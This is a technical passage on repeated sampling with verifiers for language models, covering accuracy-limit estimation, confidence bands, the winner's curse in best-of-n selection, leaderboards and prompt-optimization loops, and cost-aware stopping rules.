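The same approach estimates f from the number of wrong answers the verifier accepts on each problem. Correct answers are scarce on hard problems, so Iyengar's simpler model uses a single t for all of them. The last step is to average precision over each problem's fitted distribution, then over the problems.

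Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend the beta-binomial model over the common method of fitting a power law to the measured coverage curve. The points on that curve all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. A term that dominates the curve at ten attempts may be negligible at a thousand. The beta-binomial model doesn't require fitting the curve, and it allows different numbers of samples for different problems.

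Kazdan and colleagues draw more samples on the hardest problems, which determine coverage at large k. For estimating the accuracy limit, extra samples are most useful on problems with precision near 50%. Doubling the odds of a correct sample there raises precision from 50% to 67%, but on a very hard problem it may raise precision only from 2% to 4%.

A beta distribution can still fit badly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solves 126 of 127 GSM8K problems more than 20% of the time and the other 0.13% of the time. Singh and Singh found that a beta-binomial forecast for this model understated the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. Such an error matters less for the accuracy limit if f is well above zero. With t = 90% and f = 5%, precision is only 1.8% at a solve rate of 0.1%, close to the 0% at a solve rate of zero. With f = 0, precision is 100% at a solve rate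 of 0.1%, so mistaking that rate for zero removes the problem's full contribution to the limit.

### When a judge's errors depend on difficulty

Using the same t and f for every problem can bias the forecast even if both averages are exact. Iyengar showed this on GPQA with language-model judges, by predicting the improvement from taking the majority of nine verdicts on each answer instead of relying on one. Iyengar made the predictions from 32 samples per problem on one set of problems and measured the real gains on another.

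| Samples per problem in use | Real gain | Predicted from pooled judge rates | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 points | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 points | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 points | 10.0 | 4.6 |

The pooled rates overstated the gain by a factor of two or more because the judges' error rates vary with problem difficulty. Across problems, the rank correlation with difficulty was 0.54 for the true positive rate and 0.65 for the false positive rate. Iyengar ruled out two other explanations. A more flexible distribution of solve rates didn't reduce the error, and the formula matched simulations to within 0.2 points when it used each problem's true rates.

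The problem-by-problem prediction used each problem's own answers and the share of judges that accepted each answer, then averaged over problems. This pairs hard problems with the judges' error rates on those problems. With fewer labels, a user can fit p, t and f jointly and let them correlate. The joint model reduced the forecast error from 5.4 points to 2.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, where a language-model verifier is more lenient on easy issues, but increased it from 2.1 points to 2.6 on CodeContests.

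To choose between the two models, Iyengar fits both to half of the samples on every problem, uses each to predict the accuracy with all the samples, and keeps the one whose prediction is closer to the measured accuracy. The BIC, a standard criterion that compares models on the data used to fit them, selected the wrong model on all three datasets Iyengar tried.

### Attaching an interval

The confidence interval depends on whether the estimate is for the sampled problems alone or also for others like them. If it is also for others, the choice of problems is often the largest source of error. In the two-type model from the previous section, precision is 96.4% on easy problems and 37.4% on hard ones. Even if we knew the precision on every sampled problem exactly, a random set of 100 problems would give a 95% interval of about ±6 points around the limit. Quadrupling the number of problems would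 halve this interval, but drawing more samples on the same problems wouldn't narrow it.

A bootstrap is a convenient way to include both sources of error. The user draws problems at random from the sample, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then repeats the whole fit. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The user should resample whole problems rather than individual answers, because answers to the same problem share its difficulty.

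The bootstrap fails when false positives are rare. If the sample contains none, neither does any resample, so without a prior on f every estimate of f is zero. The calculation with 300 rejected answers reflects the uncertainty better in that case.

### How well the forecasts have done

No one can observe the limit directly, but a user can forecast accuracy at a larger sample budget and then check the forecast against measured accuracy. Iyengar compared the fitted formula with a power law fitted to measured accuracy at small budgets. The table gives the average error in percentage points over all budgets beyond the labelled sample, up to the maximum shown.

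| Task and verifier | Largest budget | Fitted formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, model verdicts at a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, highest score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage only | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

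The power law misses by 7.6 points in the first row because it keeps predicting growth after accuracy has levelled off. This row is the easiest test for the formula, since the simulated verifier's false positive rates came from a beta distribution, the same family the method fits. With real unit tests, the formula's advantage shrinks to about half a point. The power law is better when the highest-scoring answer is selected, because the formula is then very sensitive to how the scores are distributed near the top.

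In the three rows with real accept/reject verdicts, the formula's error is from whichever of the two verifier models did better on that dataset, which a user wouldn't know in advance. With the automatic choice, the errors are 2.4, 1.7 and 3.5 points, still lower than the power law's.

These forecasts used new samples on the same problems, so they don't include the error from moving to new problems, which can be larger. When Iyengar split the 140 CodeContests problems into random halves, the accuracy of the same setup differed between the halves by up to 3–8 points. It is therefore better to test the forecast on problems set aside before any fitting.

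### Certifying a whole accuracy curve

Users often want to compare accuracy at every budget from 1 to 64 samples and pick the best. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at one budget chosen in advance, but the chance that at least one of 64 such intervals is wrong is higher than 5%. Picking the budget with the highest measured accuracy also favours budgets whose measurements are too high by luck, a bias the next section examines for single answers. The user needs a band that contains the whole accuracy curve with 95% probability, so that it still holds at whichever budget looks best.

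With such a band, the user can rule out any budget where the band's upper end is below its lower end at another budget. If the band is ±3 points everywhere, the budget where its lower end is highest is at most 6 points less accurate than the best one.

Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, measured how many answers this guarantee requires. They had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna answer 100 mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The verifier scored each answer by the average log-probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Drawing 64 answers per question, 6,400 in total, gives an unbiased estimate at every budget. A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 answers to guarantee a band of ±1/32, about 3 percentage points.

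Much of the variance in the estimate comes from treating the questions as a random draw. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, one the model always gets right and one it never does. Asking each question once gives the exact average, 50%, but picking a question at random twice could give 0%, 50% or 100%. On 185 other sets of scored answers, Sarkar and Baichoo found that differences between questions typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance at a budget of 64. Sampling every question equally often avoids that part of the variance.

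Visiting every question equally often saves nothing by itself, because the standard interval is just as wide either way. The audit therefore visits every question twice in each step, with fresh answers each time. The two results for a question differ only because of randomness within that question, and the average squared difference is twice the variance within questions. The audit uses this to narrow the band, and it stops drawing long runs of answers once the band is narrow enough at the larger budgets. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it needed 79,133 answers on average and cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed design.

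The audit needed 6,160 correctness labels, because a label matters only when an answer scores higher than every earlier answer in its run. The kth answer does this with probability 1/k, so a run of 64 needs fewer than five labels on average.

How many labels the audit saves depends on the precision required. For a band of ±1/16, the audit needed more labels than the most efficient alternative on all 185 sets, because its first two complete rounds alone used more than a fixed design. For ±1/64, it needed fewer labels on 179 of the sets.

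Sarkar and Baichoo also tried a bootstrap band, which resampled answers within each question. The nominal 95% band missed part of the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the 46 expected, and chance could explain much of the difference. The certified audit's bands contained the whole curve in all 3,255 runs, but they are deliberately conservative.

On the MMLU-Pro questions, coverage rose from 73.6% with one answer to 96.0% with 64, while the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer rose only to 76.7%. The bands imply a gap of more than 12 points at 64 samples.

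This guarantee covers only the 100 listed questions and budgets up to 64. As an earlier section explained, accuracy data at small budgets cannot determine the limit for a scored verifier without further assumptions, however much data there is. To extend the band to unseen questions from the same source, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin on each side. With 64 budgets and 100 questions, the margin is 20 percentage points and the combined confidence drops to 90%. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 6 points.

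## Why the winning answer's score is too high

Best-of-n submits the answer with the highest score. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, so on average the winning score overstates the answer's quality. Anyone who uses the score to estimate quality needs to correct for this.

### Bidding for oil

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described this effect in 1971. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains their argument. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to all of them. None knows how much oil it holds, so each relies on its own experts. Even if the experts are right on average, some estimates are too high, and the companies with high estimates tend to bid most and win. The more rivals the winner outbids, the larger its overestimate is likely to be.

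The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate an object's value on average. In an experiment that Thaler describes, MBA students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Thaler distinguishes between a version of the curse in which the winner loses money and one in which the winner may still profit, but less than expected. Two studies of the same Gulf of Mexico oil lease sales show why the difference matters. One found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. The other used different assumptions about prices and discounting and found that the companies would have made a profit, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

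### Proving that the winner's estimate is too high

The same bias arises without an auction, when one person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero whatever the true values are. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof:

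V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_w. b depends only on the true values, so V_b − μ_b averages zero. The winner's error, V_w − μ_w, therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate.

The proof holds even if the errors aren't normal or independent, but the size of the bias depends on their distribution and correlation. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

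The bias shrinks as the options differ more, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the bias is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 originally published. At two standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best one 92% of the time, but the bias is still 0.21.

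### The size of the bias with normal scores

In best-of-n, the answers usually differ in quality as well as in the verifier's error. Suppose that across the generator's answers to a problem, true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The verifier adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The score's variance is then τ² + σ², and the share of it that comes from quality is the score's reliability:

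λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Among answers with score S, average quality is λS. So, on average,

winner's score = mₙ √(τ² + σ²)

winner's true quality = λ mₙ √(τ² + σ²)

The overestimate is the difference, (1 − λ) mₙ √(τ² + σ²). *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for any system that picks the highest-scoring item, including best-of-n and model selection.

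If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is one half and the averages are:

| Samples | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's true quality is 71% of the best answer's in every row. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) proves that in this normal model, this ratio equals the correlation between quality and score for any number of samples above one.

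### An overrated winner can still be a good choice

The winner among 100 answers gets a score 1.77 higher than its actual quality. But a random answer has an average quality of 0, so choosing by score also improved quality by 1.77. With 1,000 samples, the overestimate is larger and the submitted answer is better. This is the milder version of the winner's curse, in which the winner makes a smaller profit than expected.

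Selection does harm only when answers with winning scores tend to be worse than the average answer. This can happen if wrong answers have a heavier tail of high scores than right answers, as an earlier section explained and *Whether or Where?* (2026) also proves. An overestimate alone isn't evidence of harm, because it also occurs when selection works well.

### What a "pass" is worth

An accept/reject verifier reports "passed" for every answer it accepts. A user who reads this as "correct" overestimates the answer's chance of being right by one minus the precision. In the first worked example, with a solve rate of 20%, t = 90% and f = 5%, the overestimate is 18 percentage points. If the solve rate drops to 1%, it is 85 points.

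Extra samples widen the gap between passes and successes because fewer runs end in abstention. In the first example, counting passes as successes would overstate the success rate by 4 points with one sample and 18 points with 20.

An experiment on GSM8K shows a larger gap. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) grades samples against the right answers, then flips some of the verdicts at random. Best-of-32 accuracy is 77.2% with no flips, which equals coverage, and 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped. At that flip rate, every sample has at least a 10% chance of passing, so if the flips are independent, at least one of the 32 passes on more than 96% of problems. Nearly every submitted answer has therefore passed, but only about half are right. Selection is still very useful, since accuracy is only 21% when the verdicts are coin flips.

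### Correcting the score

The usual remedy is to treat the score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which describes how good answers tend to be before anyone scores them. In the normal model, this moves every score part of the way back towards the prior mean:

corrected score = prior mean + λ × (score − prior mean)

With λ = 0.5 and a prior mean of 0, a winning score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which matches the winner's average true quality.

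The correction can change which answer wins only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and another scores 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, which gives corrected scores of 1.0 and 1.2, so the second answer is the better choice.

Choosing by correct Bayesian estimates removes the bias entirely, as Smith and Winkler claimed in a 2006 paper. Here, each answer's estimate is its average true quality given all the scores. The user looks only at the scores, so the scores determine the winner. For any set of scores, the winner's average true quality is therefore its estimate, by definition, and the error averages zero. It then also averages zero overall, whether or not the distributions are normal.

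This works because a Bayesian estimate is right on average among answers with the same scores, while an unbiased estimate is right on average among answers of the same true quality. The user can see the scores but not the true quality.

Some scores therefore need no correction. Suppose that on a given problem, 90% of the answers that a verifier scores at 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score. If the samples are independent, the losing scores have no bearing on whether the winner is correct, so a winner that scores 0.9 is also correct 90% of the time. But a verifier can be well calibrated over all samples and still be miscalibrated at the highest scores or on the hardest problems. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore also measures calibration on the winners alone. It groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share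 that are correct.

An accept/reject verifier's result can be corrected by reporting the precision instead of "passed". On a mixed set of problems, this should be the precision for the specific attempt that was accepted. In the earlier two-type model, it falls from 83.5% at the first attempt to 38.1% at the fourth.

A best-of-n user can look at how many samples passed. In the same model with four samples, the submitted answer has a 95% chance of being right if all four passed, but only 38% if just one did, because a single pass out of four suggests that the problem is hard.

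### Wrong priors and shared errors

The guarantee holds only if the prior is right. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the remedy, objects in a comment that it isn't obvious which prior to use. In the normal example, suppose the user believes that quality has a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. The correction then uses a reliability of 0.8 and gives the winner of 100 answers a score of 2.84 instead of 1.77, so more than half of the original overestimate remains. If the user believes the standard deviation is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.71, which is as far below 1.77 as 2.84 is above it.

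An error in the prior mean also makes the corrected score wrong. If answers to a hard problem average −1 but the user assumes 0, the corrected score is 0.5 too high. With accept/reject verdicts, the equivalent mistake is to calculate precision on a hard problem using the average solve rate across problems.

Users can estimate the reliability by having a judge score the same answers twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This works only if the judge's errors are independent each time. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a consistent bias toward a certain style. The two sets of scores then correlate at 0.75, although the true reliability is 0.5. Scoring the winner a second time gives 2.66 on average, which is lower than its average first score of 3.55 but still well above its average true quality of 1.77.

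Adding more judges has the same weakness if they were trained alike. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

An evaluator built from separate data can still repeat the mistakes of the model that chose the answer. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that when one predictive model chooses a policy and another estimates its benefit, training them on separate data doesn't remove the winner's curse if the models have systematic errors. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method that evaluates the policy with a predictive model still reported employment gains of about 60%. For best-of-n, a second reward model is therefore a weaker check than labels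 that don't depend on any such model.

Some errors affect every answer to a problem equally, for example when a judge misreads the question and overrates them all. These errors can't change which answer wins, so the average overestimate is smaller when they make up more of the noise. If half of the noise variance is common to all 100 answers, the overestimate falls from 1.77 to 1.02, and shrinking the winning score by half overcorrects. But the common error can still be large on any one problem, and comparing the answers' scores won't reveal it.

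### Leaderboards

Picking the best of several generators or verifiers on a labelled test set has the same bias, because each measured accuracy depends partly on which tasks are in the set. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-Bench Verified, two of the 173 systems were tied for the lead at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high, which lowers both systems to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

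The correction estimates the overstatement by repeating the original selection on random samples of tasks. Each sample contains 268 tasks drawn with replacement from the full 500. The correction finds the system that scores highest on the sample and records how far that score exceeds the same system's score on all 500 tasks. The estimate is the average excess over 5,000 samples, scaled down because the real leaderboard has more tasks than each sample. The samples are smaller than 500 because the gaps between nearly tied systems are partly luck, and full-size samples would make the correction count too much of each gap as real.

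To test the correction, Xu and colleagues picked a leader on half of the tasks and measured it on the other half, repeating this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The estimated overstatement on the full benchmarks ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. The top two systems come first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place system comes first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier because results on the tasks don't reliably distinguish them.

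### Loops that keep the best version

Many systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees some of its failures and writes four new versions. The loop adopts the highest-scoring version if it beats the current one. The researchers also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

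In a preregistered study with 20 rounds per run, the final score on a 16-question selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for classifying questions, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K.

Here the bias can lead to a bad decision, because the loop compares the winner with an instruction it could have kept. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites were real improvements. If measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, a rewrite that lowers accuracy by 5 points has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears to add 2.6 points on average, so the loop adopts the harmful rewrite and records it as an improvement.

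Hu and Tang derive how large a measured gain should be before the loop accepts a rewrite. If the true effects of rewrites are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and each measurement has independent normal noise with standard deviation e, the threshold is −μe²/s². For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, s is 5 points and e is 10 points, the loop should reject any measured gain below 20 points. Stricter rules improved single decisions on fresh questions, but none of those tested reliably beat keeping every rewrite that scored better over whole runs.

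Prompt optimizers have the same problem. Hu and Tang used 16 validation questions to run GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt and returns the version with the best validation score. On question classification, the reported gain was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt was really 0.9 points worse. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives a similar example with another optimizer, SkillOpt, on the question-answering set HotpotQA. One edit raised the F1 score, a measure of answer overlap, from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection set, but lowered the score on unused questions by 3.22 points.

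The winner's curse can also make an optimizer's choice look worse than it was. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the final prompt from each of 12 prompt-optimization runs with the run's other candidates on 1,000 test examples. The best candidate in hindsight is also selected by a noisy score, so its measured lead over the chosen prompt is too large. After correcting for this, the optimizers' choices lost about zero balanced accuracy on average, and the confidence interval ruled out a loss above 0.011. The same bias would affect an audit that compares a verifier's pick with the answer a noisy judge scored highest.

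### When the bias protects against bad updates

A model that has won a comparison is harder to replace because an update has to beat its inflated score, which reflects luck as well as real accuracy. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this to save test runs. Testing an update against the current model on fresh questions takes two runs per question. Reusing the questions that model was selected on takes one, because the current model's results are already available, so 256 new runs give 256 comparisons instead of 128.

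Their test counts the questions the update fixes and those it breaks. If the update is no better, a changed result is no more likely to be a fix than a break, so the test accepts the update only if the chance of getting at least that many fixes from coin flips is 5% or less. If 11 results change, at least nine must be fixes, because the chance is 3.3% for nine and 11.3% for eight.

Chen and Li prove that reusing the questions leaves at most a 5% chance of accepting an update that isn't an improvement, even when the candidate models tend to fail on the same questions. The proof requires independent questions and an update procedure fixed before anyone sees the selection results. But reuse also makes real improvements harder to confirm. In Chen and Li's two new sets of experiments, reuse was not clearly more accurate overall than fresh testing on the same budget.

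This protection doesn't correct the winner's score, and correcting it still requires fresh labels. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took 128 evaluations. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the gain's typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the scores with the loop's own data also removed most of the bias on average, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings because all the candidates shared part of the error.

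## Choosing how many samples to draw when wrong answers cost something

An abstention and a wrong answer lower accuracy equally, but a wrong answer often does more harm. A coding agent that gives up leaves the bug for a programmer to fix, while one that submits a plausible but faulty patch may add a new bug. Extra samples replace abstentions with a mix of correct and wrong answers, so whether they help depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

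### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct submission, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong submission. If a correct patch saves an hour of work and a faulty one takes four hours to find and repair, c is 4.

An answer that is correct with probability q has an expected reward of q − c(1 − q). This is better than abstaining only if

q > c/(1 + c)

At c = 1 the answer must be more than 50% likely to be correct, and at c = 4 more than 80%.

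*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same scoring but starts from the required confidence. If that threshold is 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Jiang traces the idea to the "reject option" that Chow analysed in 1970. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in a test's instructions and suggests 50%, 75% or 90%, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, apparently a misprint. It notes that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users.

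### The stopping rule

On a single problem, precision is the same at every attempt, so if samples are free, either every attempt is worth making or none is. In the first worked example, the verifier accepts nine correct answers for every two wrong ones, so sampling until it accepts an answer is worthwhile if c is below 4.5. If c is higher, it's better not to sample at all.

On a mixed set, precision usually falls with each attempt because the problems still unanswered are harder. Let wᵢ be the share of problems of type i. Such a problem reaches attempt k with probability (1 − sᵢ)^(k−1), so attempt k changes the average reward by

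Σ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ)^(k−1) × (aᵢ − c fᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

This is positive exactly when the precision of an acceptance at attempt k exceeds c/(1 + c), so the rule is to keep sampling only while that holds.

In the earlier two-type model, precision at the first four attempts is 83.5%, 58.0%, 41.8% and 38.1%. The rule gives these results:

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Precision needed | Best number of attempts | Average reward at that number | Average reward with unlimited attempts |
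|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 41.2% | 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0 | 0 | −2.12 |

A user who ignores the rule and samples until the verifier accepts an answer loses less than 0.01 at c = 0.7, but at c = 4 doing so turns a small gain into a large loss.

If c is below about 0.6, sampling in this model is always worthwhile, because precision never falls below 37.4%. Real sets often include problems with solve rates close to zero, and then precision can keep falling. For solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with t = 100% and the same f everywhere, the earlier result for false-positive amplification gives odds of 1 to kf that an answer accepted at attempt k is correct. Attempt k is then worth making only if

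k < 1/(cf)

With f = 10%, the best number of attempts is nine when c = 1 (the tenth breaks even) and two when c = 4. Halving f roughly doubles the best number.

Stroebl and colleagues, who introduced the two-type model, calculate each attempt's reward in their appendix by multiplying its expected value by the chance of reaching it. Their printed equation for this chance appears to count earlier rejections twice. It weights each type by its share of the problems still unanswered, which already reflects those rejections, and then multiplies by the probability of the same rejections. With the original shares of 58% and 42%, the chance of reaching the second attempt is 33%, but the printed equation gives 56%. The error exaggerates the effect of later attempts on the total reward, but it doesn't change the best number of attempts because it can't turn a gain into a loss.

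### Without a cost, more samples never reduce accuracy

If c = 0 and samples are free, an accept/reject system never loses accuracy by sampling more. Iyengar proves this for a single problem with independent samples, and it then also holds for the average over many problems. When a reward curve for one of these systems bends downward, the cost of wrong answers is responsible. (As an earlier section explained, this doesn't always hold when the system submits the highest-scoring answer.)

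### The experiment on HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured these reward curves with real programs. They generated 200 samples for each HumanEval task and used the original unit tests as the verifier. For every limit K up to 200, the system submitted the first program that passed within K attempts. It earned 1 if the program was correct, lost c if it was wrong, and earned nothing if no program passed. They set c to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the samples.

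In plots for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best limit at c = 4 was at most five attempts, even though the calculation treated computation as free. The paper also reports that the best limit is zero if the cost of a wrong answer is high enough. The curves for GPT-4o, the strongest model on these tasks, were nearly flat because it solves most tasks either right away or almost never.

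The best limit was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, especially at low values of c, because their false discovery rate rises more slowly with each attempt. The reason for this slower rise is unknown, so a limit found for one model may not suit another. Stroebl and colleagues give no evidence about which value of c applies in any real deployment.

### Lenient labels make the rule stop too late

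The stopping rule depends on the precision at each attempt, which a user can estimate from labelled samples. If the labels count wrong answers as correct, the rule allows too many attempts.

The mathematics answers that Rao and colleagues had graded show how large this error can be. On problems that needed five to eight attempts, human experts judged 51% of the accepted answers correct, so submitting them pays only if c is below 1.04. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the language-model judges, passed 87.4% of such answers, which would justify submitting them at any c up to 6.9. At c = 4, a user who trusted the judge would expect to gain 0.37 per submission, but by the human grades would lose 1.45. (The gap would be smaller for a user who needs only the right result, not sound reasoning.)

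### When looking one attempt ahead is enough

The rule compares stopping now with making exactly one more attempt, so it doesn't account for how a poor attempt might lead to better ones later. An optimal stopping problem is called monotone if, once one more step isn't worth taking, no later step is worth taking either. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that looking one step ahead is optimal for these problems, though some extra conditions must hold if the number of steps is unlimited.

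Repeated sampling is monotone if precision falls with every attempt, as it does when t and f are the same on all problems and t exceeds f. It may not be monotone if the verifier is strict on some hard problems and lenient on others. For example, in the earlier variant of the two-type model, f is zero on half of the hard problems and 50% on the other half. Precision falls from 67.1% at the second attempt to 63.7% at the third, then rises to 73.3% at the fourth and keeps rising.

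At c = 2 the required precision is 66.7%, so the one-step rule stops after two attempts, with an average reward of 0.34. Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives an average reward of 0.45, because the third attempt lowers the average slightly but later attempts raise it by more. Where f may vary this much, the user should calculate the total expected reward for every possible limit and choose the limit with the highest total.

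### Using extra samples to judge difficulty

At c = 10, the best number of attempts in the original two-type model is zero, and Stroebl and colleagues describe models for which this is the case as effectively useless. That conclusion assumes the system submits the first answer the verifier accepts. A user can instead treat the number of samples that pass as evidence of how hard the problem is, as in the previous section, and submit an answer only if most of them pass.

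With four samples per problem, all four pass on 39% of problems, and the submitted answer is then correct 95% of the time. Submitting only in those cases earns an average reward of 0.20 at c = 10, compared with zero for not trying. At c = 4, it's best to submit when at least three of the four pass. This earns 0.34, nearly three times the 0.12 from a single attempt.

This method works because the model assumes that the verifier has the same false positive rate on every problem. If the tests for a hard problem have a large gap, most wrong programs will pass them, and four passes would be weak evidence of how difficult the problem is. So the user should check the precision for each number of passes on labelled problems before relying on it.

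A user who could recognise the easy problems in advance would do even better by sampling until acceptance on those and abstaining on the rest. This would earn 0.35 at c = 10 and 0.54 at c = 1, compared with zero and 0.47 for the best limit without that knowledge.

### If each sample has a price

Suppose each sample reduces the total reward by d, where a correct answer is worth 1. An attempt on a still unanswered problem is worth making only if its expected reward is greater than d. In the two-type model with c = 1, the second attempt has an expected reward of 0.07, so the best number of attempts falls from two to one when d is above 0.07.

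When the verifier gives scores, the cost of each sample can also limit how many are worth drawing. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each generation as a closed box that costs something to open and contains a random reward. If the reward distribution is known, the best rule, due to Weitzman, is to stop once the expected improvement from opening one more box is less than its cost. Their algorithm learns the distribution as it samples. On two sets of prompts for chat assistants, it matched best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations on average. Because the rule relies on the reward model's scores, it may stop at an answer that the reward model overrates.

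### Stricter thresholds for more samples

A user whose verifier gives scores can also choose the threshold, and the best choice depends on the number of samples.

This example uses a solve rate of 20% and the two thresholds from the section on scored verifiers. The strict threshold accepts 20% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the looser one accepts 75% and 10%. With one sample, accuracy is 4% at the strict threshold and 15% at the looser one. The strict threshold is the better choice from 32 samples onwards when c = 0, and from 12 onwards when c = 1. When c = 2, the looser threshold loses on average at any number of samples, because its precision is 65%, below the required 67%.

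Iyengar found a similar pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that a patch is correct. With one run of the coding agent per issue, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, as mentioned earlier. Iyengar's planning method, which fits the accuracy formula to labelled samples, used no verifier for one run, a lenient threshold for two runs and a stricter one for four or more.

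| Choice of threshold, for 1 to 16 runs per issue | Average shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|
| Planned, with error rates that vary by issue | 0.3 points |
| Planned, with pooled error rates | 2.4 points |
| Always 0.5 | 2.6 points |
| No verifier, random run | 3.6 points |

The pooled version did worse partly because it chose the strictest threshold for 16 runs. With two or more runs, submitting the highest-scoring patch was more accurate than using any of the thresholds, and the gap reached 4.4 points at 16 runs.

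These results measure accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. If wrong patches are penalized, filtering even a single run can raise the reward. The 0.5 threshold rejects 23% of the correct patches, which lowers the reward by 0.074. At c = 1, rejecting 11% of the wrong patches would make up for this. Any verifier that rejects wrong patches at a higher rate than correct ones would reject more than 23% of the wrong ones at this threshold.

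### Spending the saved samples on other problems

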